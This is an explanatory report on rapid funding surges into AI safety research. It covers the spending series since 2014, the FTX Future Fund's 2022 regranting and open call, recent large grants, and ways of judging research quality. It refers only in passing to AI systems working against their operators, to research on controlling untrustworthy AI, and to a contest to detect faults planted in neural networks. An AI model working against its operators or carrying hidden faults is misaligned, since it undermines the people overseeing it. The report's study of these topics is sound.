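# Rapid funding surges into AI safety and their effect on research quality

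## How AI safety research is funded and how its quality can be judged

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. These harms range from a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon to a system working against its own operators. Alignment is the part of the field that works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2014, two small institutes did almost all AI safety work, on a combined budget of less than $2 million a year. In 2026, one foundation alone expects to commit more than $1 billion. Funding has grown in bursts, with a contraction after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it is far from clear that sudden increases produce research as good as gradual growth would.

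AI safety research comes in two broad forms, conceptual and empirical. Conceptual researchers define problems, build theory or test arguments, often without experiments or early measurable results. In agent foundations, for example, they use mathematics to work out how an idealised agent would reason and choose, before anyone has built one. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models and report measured results. A typical product is Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that testers give to new models before release.

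AI safety research began as mostly conceptual and is now mostly empirical. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) uses a hand-built table of 323 events in the field's history, and classifies 67% of events in 2005–2013 as foundations and strategy, compared with 6% in 2024–2026. The early figure rests on only nine events, and the author searched recent years far more thoroughly than earlier ones, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

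### Who pays, and for what

Foundations mainly fund organisations, covering salaries, offices and computing, and increasingly the cost of starting new ones. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the crowdfunding platform Manifund. Smaller funds have supported people whom a large foundation would struggle to assess one by one. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, typically gave about $25,000 to someone who wanted to retrain or work independently.

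Individual donors fund what they think the field lacks. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and favours work on restricting AI, such as liability laws and off-switches. Many private donors, large and small, have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good.

Governments pay for public institutes that test AI models and for university research. AI companies pay mainly for their own safety staff and the computing those staff use. They also fund a little outside work. For example, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 projects that share just over $5 million.

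### The yearly spending series

Nobody has counted AI safety funding the same way from the start, so any long series combines counts made under different rules. The earliest figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which added up the budgets of groups working explicitly on risks from superintelligent machines. It published them in February 2017, so the often-quoted $9 million for that year is a forecast. The main source for the middle years is McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a 2023 post with later updates that draws on the grant databases of the main funds. It also cites a $40 million estimate for 2019 from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The 2021 figure comes from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

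For 2024, the table uses the total that Coefficient Giving reports for itself in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The last two rows add up the amounts for the funders in Manifund's bulletin.

| Year | Estimate | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of known groups, company teams included |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Same |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Same |
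| 2017 | $9.1 million | Same, forecast early in the year |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Effective altruist spending |
| 2021 | about $82 million | Coefficient Giving's technical grants only |
| 2022 | about $117 million | Four main funds |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Three main funds |
| 2024 | at least $168 million | Coefficient Giving only |
| 2025 | about $566 million | Eight funders |
| 2026 | about $1.85 billion | Thirteen funders, expected for the full year |

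The last two totals include some double counting, because several of these funders give to or through one another. Some of the amounts are also targets. Manifund's $200 million figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is a goal from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Even after a large deduction for both problems, giving in 2026 is running at more than double the 2025 level.

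Manifund also runs Trace, a public database of grants, which offers a rough check on total funding. *Announcing Trace* gave a running total of $2.8 billion in August 2026, and by 1 November it had reached $3.5 billion. If the bulletin's figures are roughly right, more than half of all the money Trace has recorded moved in the past two years. However, Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that its staff guessed the totals of funders that do not report. For one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace shows $47 million but itemises only 9% of it.

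### What the series leaves out

The biggest omission is spending inside AI companies. CEA's 2017 figure includes it ($2.1 million of $9.1 million), but the later rows of the table do not. McAleese separately estimated this spending at $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, by guessing the size of each safety team and multiplying by roughly twice the average salary. The calculation used 164 employees for Anthropic, so the estimate is long out of date, and McAleese thought it too low even then because of the companies' spending on computing.

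More recently, Olson estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that safety roles make up a tiny part of the companies' total staff, and *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at the companies' publications. Neither measure converts into dollars, and a small share of a very large budget could still exceed everything in the table.

Government money is missing too. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million for ARIA, a British research funding agency, and concludes that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023. That conclusion looks wrong, because the same dataset lists about $335 million in grants from all sources between 2024 and mid-2026, while Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025. The dataset includes the government programmes but omits many of the private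 grants.

Private grants are easy to miss. Coefficient Giving's public database omits its largest AI safety grant ever, the $160 million it gave in 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A reader commenting on *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) said the database might lack as much as half of a recent year's spending on global catastrophic risks. One-off gifts can also distort comparisons between years. McAleese's chart excludes a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, received in 2021. Including it would make the 2021 total larger than that of any other year before 2026.

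Estimates of AI safety funding depend as much on what counts as AI safety as on which grants are missing. For 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million in technical grants from Coefficient Giving, in a tally made before the year ended. The foundation's own figure of $168 million also covers security and fieldbuilding (training and support for people entering the field). Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times the size of AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450–750 million from all donors. A claim that funding rose or fell means little unless both totals use the same definition.

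Finally, grant totals are an imperfect measure of research effort, because grants commit money to be spent over time and the cost of research varies. Coefficient Giving's technical grants jumped to $43 million in 2017, nearly five times CEA's estimate of what the whole field would spend that year. Most of the jump came from one $30 million grant to OpenAI. CEA also noted that a researcher who moved from a nonprofit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in its model but would not necessarily produce ten times as much. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing, so some of the growth since 2024 reflects higher research costs.

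### Which years count as a surge

A funding surge occurs when available money grows faster than the field can add people who can judge, supervise and do the research. Spending doubled in 2015 and again in 2016, but this was not a surge, because the number of organisations with AI safety programmes grew from two to more than 50 over the same period and the sums stayed small. However, CEA worried that slow hiring at new university centres would hold back spending in 2017, an early hint that hiring could lag behind funding.

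The years 2021 and 2022 fit the definition better. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation that lasted nine months, gave about $32 million to AI safety in half a year, on top of roughly $85 million from the three other main funds in 2022. Expected funding rose more than actual payments did. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023), the fund's collapse removed several hundred million dollars a year that people had been counting on. Total funding from the main funds fell by about a third in 2023.

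Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and are on course to almost triple in 2026, and the foundation says its main constraint is staff time. One of its grantmakers wrote in a May 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that each unfilled position usually leaves tens of millions of dollars unspent for another year.

A reader of that post objected that five well-known organisations could each use another $10 million at once. The grantmaker replied that an organisation's extra spending may do some good and still fall short of the funding bar, the lowest expected value at which a funder will approve a grant. The exchange illustrates absorptive capacity, which is the amount of extra money a field can spend in a given time without a marked fall in the value of what the money buys. Almost any organisation can spend more, so the spending itself is little evidence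 that the field absorbed the money well.

Absorptive capacity also changes with time and earlier spending. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need months or years to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years, when many new donors may arrive. On that view, a funder should deliberately give somewhat more than the field can comfortably use at the time. The argument holds only if the early money produces people who can later supervise and judge others, which hiring more people does not guarantee.

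### Measures of research quality

Citations are the easiest measure to collect. They show which papers other researchers noticed, but citation counts rise as a field grows, even if the papers being cited are no better. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 papers in 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and 1,777 in 2025. If the average number of citations per paper stayed the same, the 2025 papers made about 70 times as many citations as the 2021 papers. Citation counts are also a poor measure of conceptual work, much of which appears as posts on internet forums.

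Expert ratings can take account of importance, and they work for arguments as well as experiments. But experts are few, often know the people they rate, and disagree with one another. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker doubted some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent choices and wondered whether its evaluators would have made them with more time and context. The forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in* says that most agent foundations work falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, but that the foundation may be wrong about some of it. Ratings can also look worse over time. One commenter on the grantmaker's post called the 2017 OpenAI grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

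Replication, in which other researchers repeat a study to see whether the result holds, is the best protection against false findings. It does not show whether a finding matters, since even a trivial benchmark score can replicate perfectly. Checking a mathematical proof serves the same purpose as replicating a study. Researchers cannot replicate an argument about how future systems will behave.

Later use by others is harder to fake. AI companies and government institutes run Cybench on new models, which is decent evidence that the test is useful. But people also adopt research for reasons other than safety. RLHF grew out of safety research and became standard practice across the industry, in large part because it makes chatbots more pleasant and easier to sell. Its wide use doesn't show how much it reduced the danger from advanced AI. Use also takes years to show, and a paper that persuades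 people to abandon a bad idea may have no users.

Donors ultimately want progress on AI safety itself, but there is no agreed way to measure it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest home of agent foundations research, moved from research to communications and policy in 2024 without having solved its central problems. Observers can reasonably call its earlier work either a failure or a useful demonstration of how hard the problems are. Funders tend to rely on things they can count. Coefficient Giving's published list of successes includes 4,500 people enrolled in courses and the share of a training programme's alumni who stayed in the field. The foundation chose these figures itself, and they measure the workforce rather than research progress.

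### Average, best and total

Even with a perfect measure, "quality" could refer to the average paper, the best papers or the sum of everything the field produces. A surge can raise one of these while lowering another. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year on a budget of $20 million. An excellent paper is worth 100 points, a useful one 10 and a weak one nothing. Then the budget and the number of papers both triple. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers. In one, senior researchers keep doing research, and in the other, they spend so much time on newcomers that their own work suffers.

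| | Before | After, seniors still do research | After, seniors mostly manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent papers | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Useful papers | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Weak papers | 50 | 192 | 202 |
| Total points | 1,400 | 2,700 | 1,700 |
| Average per paper | 14 | 9 | 5.7 |
| Points per $1 million | 70 | 45 | 28 |

In the middle column, the average falls by more than a third while the number of excellent papers rises from 10 to 18. This can happen without anyone's work getting worse, because the average drops whenever the added papers are worth less on average than the existing ones. A funder that lowers its bar should expect this. Someone who reads papers at random would conclude that the field was in decline, although it produces nearly twice as much of value as before.

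The extra $40 million still adds less than the original $20 million did. It adds 1,300 points, or about 33 per million dollars, compared with 70 per million before the surge. By the definition above, the field has exceeded its absorptive capacity, but it is still better off than before the surge. Whether the money was well spent depends on what else the donor could have done with it.

Weak papers might also do harm by taking up readers' and reviewers' time. In the middle column, each weak paper would have to subtract about nine points, nearly as much as a useful paper adds, for the total to fall below its old level.

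The last column is more worrying because excellent papers drop from 10 to 8, even though total points rise from 1,400 to 1,700. If a useful paper is worth 1 point instead of 10, the total falls from 1,040 to 890. Much of the disagreement about funding surges is about how much a useful paper is worth compared with an excellent one. People who think a few breakthroughs will decide whether AI goes well should care mostly about the number of excellent papers, and about whether the researchers most likely to write them still have time to work.

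## The 2021–2022 expansion and the FTX Future Fund

By 2021, donors seemed ready to spend more on AI safety than they could find good uses for. *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021), a forum post that drew a long discussion, starts from this complaint, which it reports second-hand. In the second half of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $2.1 million to 34 grantees and accepted 54% of the applications it did not reject at first glance, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *Long-Term Future Fund*. A funder short of money would probably have turned more people down, although the fund also supported work outside AI, and the high acceptance rate may partly mean that weak applicants did not apply.

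### What stood between money and research

According to the 2021 post, there were enough talented people, but it was hard to assess them, train them, find research groups to employ them and, perhaps, give those groups something to work on.

Vetting was slow and shallow. Funders looked at applicants' credentials and earlier work and consulted established researchers, which favoured safe choices. The post describes a hypothetical, much stronger process in which a grantmaker talks to an applicant at length every day for a week, or spends four days on a single proposal and then checks weekly how the money is being spent. A fund could do this only with many more staff who understood the research. The alternative was to lower its standards and accept more failures, which is reasonable for small grants as long as the funder can tell sincere applicants from frauds.

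Training was scarce because university degrees suited the field poorly. The post proposes placements of two to five years inside research organisations, where newcomers would produce work that was clearly their own and that funders could later judge. But running the placements would take up researchers' time.

There were also few organisations to hire the people who came out. Each new employee needs supervision from someone the organisation already trusts, which limits how fast it can grow. A new organisation needs founders with a reputation, which people mostly earn by working at an existing organisation. The number of organisations can therefore grow only as fast as existing ones produce people ready to leave and start new ones. Research programmes are the smallest concern in the post, because the established institutes already had people working on many different things without a single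 plan.

Several commenters thought this too optimistic. One argued that nobody yet understood the alignment problem well enough to write a textbook on it, know which skills to teach, or divide the problem among separate teams. The commenter thought small bets on many approaches might still work, but large sums would mainly reward people who were good at impressing funders. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it.

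Another commenter replied that a lack of money makes this worse. Applicants learn from each rejection to guess what funders want, so generous funding should leave them freer to follow their own judgement. This makes sense for a fixed group of committed people, but a surge also changes who applies. It can give existing researchers more freedom while attracting newcomers who care mostly about the money.

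A third commenter wanted funders to give more with much less vetting, arguing that great work would get noticed and the rest would be forgotten. The objection was that the field had no reliable way to spot mediocre work. The main signals of quality were forum votes and praise from well-known researchers, and grant seekers were already trying to win both.

Some people in the discussion had trouble using money, but a researcher at a university safety lab wrote that the lab had no large computing cluster or research engineers, and that some projects had waited more than a year for someone to do them. That lab could have turned a grant into experiments fairly quickly, whereas a theorist with no agreed problem to assign could not. Absorptive capacity in 2021 was therefore probably higher for empirical work than for conceptual work, whatever their relative value.

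Funders had also unintentionally worsened the training shortage. A researcher living on short grants explained that time spent creating courses or mentoring newcomers left them with less research to show in their next application. They had dropped several field-building ideas for that reason, including some they thought more important than their research.

### How the Future Fund gave money away

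The Future Fund launched in late February 2022 with money from FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). Its leaders treated the year as an experiment in giving away large sums quickly. They tested two main methods, regranting and an open call, alongside grants chosen by staff.

Regranting gives outside individuals a budget from which they recommend grants on a funder's behalf. The fund began with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by early April, with budgets ranging from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The process went as follows:

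1. The regrantor found a person or project, often through personal contacts, and discussed the grant with them.
2. The regrantor sent a recommendation to the fund's staff.
3. Staff checked it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community.
4. Staff typically approved or rejected it within 72 hours, and the fund paid the grantee.

In its launch notice for the programme, the Future Fund (2022) told regrantors to ensure the quality of their own work. The staff check could stop a harmful grant but was not designed to judge whether a grant was among the best available. The fund was betting that a regrantor who already knew the person or the subject could judge better than a stranger reading an application.

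Fast grant decisions mattered in some cases. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund the student to work on biosecurity full time. Staff approved the grant within 24 hours, before the student had to give a law firm an answer.

The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the reward depended on whether the fund later chose to support the same projects itself. Paying for volume could have encouraged careless giving, but more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, and the group had used about $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for a six-month trial. Either regrantors were fairly selective or they had little time for the job, and a lack of money did not limit their grantmaking.

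The fund kept the regrantors' names private. Readers of its announcements pointed out that a public list would bring a flood of requests and let applicants tailor their ideas to one person's taste. But secrecy also prevented people without the right contacts from approaching a regrantor. They had to apply through the open call, a public invitation to submit applications by a deadline.

The Future Fund's open call for applications began on 28 February 2022 and lasted three weeks. The fund published a list of projects it wanted to see, advertised on Twitter and drew more than 1,700 applications. Reviewers first scored each application out of ten, with a score of 4 or more meaning it had some chance. About 43% scored at least 4, and the fund financed 9% of those. About 20% scored at least 6, and the fund financed 18% of those. It made 69 grants, an acceptance rate of about 4%.

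These percentages imply that roughly 60 of the 69 grants came from the about 340 applications that scored 6 or more. Almost 400 others scored at least 4 but less than 6, and only a handful of those were funded. Staff could quickly reject most applications and approve a few obvious ones, but they spent much of their time debating borderline cases.

The 4% acceptance rate is also weak evidence of how the fund treated serious AI safety proposals. Many of the 1,700 proposals were unrelated to the fund's goals, and it accepted a much higher share of those focused on its priorities. The rate is not directly comparable to the Long-Term Future Fund's 54%, which excludes applications rejected at first glance.

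Staff-led grants followed the usual method, in which the fund's employees heard about a project, thought it was good and paid for it. The fund had made only 25 of these grants by June, but they were large and included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

### How much of the money went to AI

The table shows the totals from the fund's June 2022 update, with averages and shares calculated from them. The parts do not add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures.

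| | All grants and investments | Total | Average | AI grants | AI total | AI share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | 60 | $11 million | 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $391,000 | 15 | $5 million | 19% |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | 1 | $5 million | 7% |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $504,000 | 76 | $20 million | 15% |

AI received about 15% of the money, less than biosecurity and disaster recovery ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). Some of the effective altruism grants helped AI safety indirectly, such as the $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears. Even if all $34 million counted as AI safety spending, AI's share would be 41%.

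Even the $20 million was concentrated. One regrant of $5 million went to Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Assuming the fund classed it under AI, this regrant raised the average AI regrant by 80%, from about $102,000 to $183,000. The Ought regrant and the single staff-led AI grant together made up about half of the AI money, and the other 74 grants averaged roughly $135,000.

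Across all causes, 110 of the 168 regrants were under $50,000, and together they totaled about $2 million. More than 20 regrants paid university students between $3,000 and $20,000 for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety. Another paid $37,500 for three months of AI safety research, and up to $490,000 went to a nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety for as many as 100 students. The number of people entering the field could therefore rise by much more than one would expect from the total spending.

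The Future Fund gave $20 million to alignment in about four months, which was a lot for a field whose three other main funds gave roughly $85 million in all of 2022. But it was a small part of what the Future Fund spent, and tiny compared with the $1 billion a year that people had started to discuss. The common picture of a flood of money into alignment is therefore partly right, but anyone who blames weak alignment research in those years on hundreds of millions of dollars from FTX overstates the amount.

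The change in who chose the projects may have been more important. Regrantors picked 60 of the 76 AI grants and directed about half of the AI money, whereas staff directed most of the fund's money overall. Vetting in AI safety thus moved from a few full-time grantmakers to a larger group of part-time ones, most of them new to the job. Whether this helped depends on the regrantors' judgement, which the June figures don't measure.

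An assessment of the surge based only on its small student grants would miss larger grants for both main kinds of research, theoretical and empirical. Through its open call, the Future Fund gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for alignment theory with students and collaborators. A $200,000 regrant supported a mathematics researcher in agent foundations. The empirical grants included $380,000 to a Cambridge researcher training language models to find flaws in other models' arguments, and $800,000 to a Berkeley project on how AI systems can learn human values that carry over to new situations.

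### Later grants and prizes

By 1 September, the fund had awarded $160 million. If the estimate of $32 million for AI safety by August is right, AI's share had risen to about a fifth. The two totals come from different counts, so the increase is approximate.

FTX money also reached two well-known safety nonprofits that year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022). Lawyers for the bankrupt exchange said in a court filing that FTX sent at least $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Those payments ran from May to September, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The June total may already include some of this money, so adding these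 amounts to it could count some grants twice.

The largest sum that people connected with Bankman-Fried and AI was an investment in exchange for shares, rather than a grant. Kahn (2022) reported in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that Bankman-Fried led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, which does safety research but also builds powerful models. The round was 29 times the size of the Future Fund's AI grants in June, which may help explain why people remember those grants as larger than they were.

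The fund also experimented with prizes, which pay for work after it is done. Regrantors put $50,000 into a contest to detect hidden faults planted in neural networks, and $250,000 into one to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Contests like these suit empirical work because organisers can score entries by a fixed rule.

In September, the Future Fund tried a much harder kind of prize, one for conceptual arguments. It published its beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. It gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and, if AGI arrived by 2070, a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential through losing control of it. Anyone whose arguments moved the 15% figure down to 7% or up to 35% could win $500,000, or $1.5 million for moving it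 below 3% or above 75%. There were similar prizes for changing the 2043 estimate.

The organisers said they offered the prizes partly because they thought outsiders had examined the fund's assumptions too little, and that a mistake could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted to know whether prizes could buy knowledge at scale. To limit their own bias, they arranged for a separate panel of skilled forecasters to review some of the entries and recommend extra awards.

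This was an unusually direct attempt to buy criticism, but the largest prizes rewarded changing the judges' opinion, which is a poor measure of quality. A careful argument that 15% was about right could win at most $200,000, as a new standard reference on the question, while an equally careful argument for 2% could win $1.5 million. The organisers acknowledged that the rules might encourage disagreement but saw no easy way to avoid this, because only a change in their beliefs would change their grants.

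The contest ended before its December deadline because the fund's team resigned in November as FTX went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy (2023), now Coefficient Giving, later ran a similar contest with $225,000 for six winners, partly to encourage people who had already started work to publish it.

### The fund's verdict on its own methods

The fund's staff liked regranting best. They thought they would otherwise have missed most of the opportunities it funded, and that these grants were about as good as those from other channels. They estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantor. By that estimate, about $6 million of the regrants depended on that deference.

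The open call disappointed the Future Fund's staff, who had hoped to attract company founders and other capable outsiders. Most of the good applications came from people already in the field or in effective altruism. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at once, but the fund wanted projects that could start small and grow. Running the call took about twice as long as planned, and staff believed they could produce more than twice as much value per hour in other ways. They did not plan to hold another open call in the following few months.

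The short timetable may explain part of the disappointment. One reader doubted that a person with a full-time job and no links to the movement could hear about the fund, come up with a project and write a proposal in three weeks. Another reader, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, did not learn of the fund until mid-April. A longer call might have found more outsiders, so this call is only weak evidence that there were no capable outsiders to find.

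The comparison of staff time also makes regranting look more efficient than it was, because it includes hours worked at the fund but not those worked by the more than 100 regrantors. Regranting shifted much of the vetting work to them, which is useful when the fund's staff time is the main shortage.

As expected, staff-led grants were good and quick to make. But staff thought that other donors would have funded most of the best ones anyway, and that a method relying on a small staff could not grow much. The ranking therefore partly reflects the fund's search for methods that could handle far more money.

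The people who had designed the programmes and approved the grants made all of these judgements within four months of launch, when almost none of the funded research existed yet. The staff acknowledged this and said it was too early to be sure of several of their conclusions.

The fund had partly randomised which people received a budget and which could only recommend grants, so a proper test could have compared the two groups' choices a few years later. One reader suggested another test, following up applicants who had scored just above and just below the cut-off. If both sets of applicants later did equally good work, the reviewers' scores carried little information near the cut-off. The fund planned to review regranting systematically after the trial ended in October, weeks before FTX failed.

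### The argument over free spending

Some people in effective altruism felt uneasy about the money well before the collapse. *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022) is by someone who had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years and found it surreal that they could now consider applying for a salary five times as high. The writer thought the movement should talk about this.

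In spring 2022, critics within the movement made two more specific complaints. The first was that student groups' spending on weekly restaurant dinners, weekend retreats and flights to conferences looked wasteful and self-serving for a movement founded on careful giving. The critics thought much of it was worth the money, but they feared it would drive away the sort of serious people the movement most wanted, including some existing members who already disliked the spending.

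The second complaint, about how people form beliefs, is more relevant to research. By 2022, students who agreed that the distant future or AI risk mattered most could get travel, paid work and useful contacts, while a few years earlier they had little to gain by agreeing. This gave them less reason to look for flaws in the argument, and might have made it awkward to publish any they found. Some student organisers reportedly promoted ideas they doubted because of the money. This matters most in areas where results take years to appear, because little besides criticism can correct a mistaken belief in the meantime.

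Other members worried more about deliberate deception than about wishful thinking. They predicted that, with enough money available, some people would work full-time on figuring out what grantmakers wanted to hear. The movement had been able to give money quickly because of trust, and that trust would be hard to keep once newcomers' motives were uncertain.

These complaints rested on anecdotes, mostly about students and community events. Nobody compared research from before and after the money arrived. The frugal culture had drawbacks too. One person who hired for the movement heard more candidates ask why such important work paid so little than why it paid so much. Low pay also keeps out people with children or without savings, and there is no reason to think they do worse research.

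Supporters of ambitious spending accepted most of the risks but thought the greater danger was doing too little. They argued that people criticise projects that fail but hardly ever criticise anyone for not starting an organisation. The movement's donors had enough wealth that spending only its expected return would mean giving about $2 billion a year, far more than existing projects could use. On this view, funders had to accept more failures and build organisations that could grow. Supporters also expected regranting to protect independent thought, because a researcher with an unpopular idea could try several funders with different tastes.

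They counted Bankman-Fried's fortune, then estimated at $24 billion, as evidence that money spent on recruiting people to the movement had paid for itself many times over. Within months the fortune was gone, which weakened that part of their case. Their argument for experimenting does not depend on that evidence, however, and one of their examples shows how the argument works.

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, for a total of $10 million. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but the last one reveals a project that can use another $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the funder's next best option. That improvement is worth $20 million, twice the cost of all 100 grants, so the 99% failure rate is acceptable.

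But the example assumes that the funder can recognise the one success. Suppose the funder also mistakes one of the failures for a success and gives it $100 million, which does half as much good as it would have elsewhere. The mistake costs $50 million, as much as the funder gains from five rounds of 100 grants at $10 million per round after expenses. The assumption is reasonable for malaria nets, because a trial can measure how many people fall ill, but much less so for alignment theory, where experts still disagree about the value of work done ten years ago.

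## Larger sources of money since 2024

Giving to AI safety began to grow again in 2024, and in 2026 a single grant exceeded everything the four main funds had paid out in 2022. Established foundations have supplied most of the new money. News reports describe far larger sums to come, but these are mainly shares in AI companies that their owners have promised to give away. People can change their plans because of these promises, but the shares cannot fund researchers until someone turns them into grants.

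### Grants since 2024

Coefficient Giving accounts for most of the growth. One of its grantmakers put its technical safety grants at about $40 million in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025. Security and fieldbuilding bring the 2025 figure to $351 million, and Coefficient Giving committed about as much again in August 2026 alone. Its large recent commitments include these:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
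|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Alignment theory and experiments |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | Technical research, including ways to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Data and benchmarks on AI progress |
| FAR.AI | $28.7 million | Technical research and fieldbuilding |
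| Jacob Tsimerman's new institute | $10 million to start | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

Redwood's grant comes to about $35 million a year and Epoch's to about $23 million, so commitments have risen faster than research spending. The category is also broad enough to include Epoch, which provides data that help people judge the risks of AI but does not try to make any system safer.

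Resolution was about a month old when it announced its grant in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, wants to use AI systems to speed up alignment theory and combine that theory with experiments. Resolution hopes to find stronger grounds for trusting advanced AI or, failing that, evidence of why alignment is hard. The second aim gives staff a reason to publish discouraging results, which matters for research quality.

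Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an unconditional $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The hiring condition protects Coefficient Giving from paying for staff whom Resolution can't find, but a group could hire quickly, collect the money and still produce little of value. Tying the money to results would also cause problems, because theory can take years and researchers might choose easy questions to be sure of the payment.

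Coefficient Giving confirmed the Resolution grant six weeks after a first conversation, and Tsimerman's grant took 12 days. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Such speed is easier to defend when the applicant has a long record, and Tsimerman has a Fields Medal. The medal is excellent evidence of mathematical ability but much weaker evidence that an institute can direct other mathematicians to useful safety problems.

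The foundation's push for bigger budgets may correct organisations' habit of asking for too little. It also makes a large request weaker evidence that the organisation itself thought it could use that much money well.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters and describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in a year, open a technical governance division and train at least 20 fellows annually. However, Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), which copies Coefficient Giving's grant records, lists $28.7 million to FAR.AI in September 2025. Coefficient Giving may therefore have supplied about 95% of the $30 million. If so, adding FAR.AI's total to Coefficient Giving's would count most of the money twice. The list of supporters is also weak evidence that five funders independently decided to give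 large sums.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more independent, but it has not grown in the same way. Its 2025 round distributed about $35 million in 89 grants. Probably about $29 million of that went to AI, and the rest to biosecurity and other causes. Manifund expects the fund to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. The average grant in 2025 was about $390,000, compared with roughly $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving by Manifund's count, so the fund still matters to smaller organisations. A new fund, Lightcone Commons, expects to add $20 million in 2026 and run four rounds a year. Its first donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz, so it is more a new way of choosing grants than a new source of money.

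The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250 million in 2026, out of the $1 billion it plans to give to all causes. The estimate covers a programme on "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. Alignment research may receive only a small part of the money.

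Governments now fund some outside alignment research too. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, which offered more than £15 million in research grants with help from other public bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, still sees a large role for private donors and said that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

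### How Anthropic shares become grants

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the share sales raised nearly $120 billion, but only about $2 billion went to existing shareholders. The company keeps the rest, after fees, and plans to spend it on computing and other business needs. The listing matters to charities because it lets founders, employees and charities eventually sell their shares on a public market.

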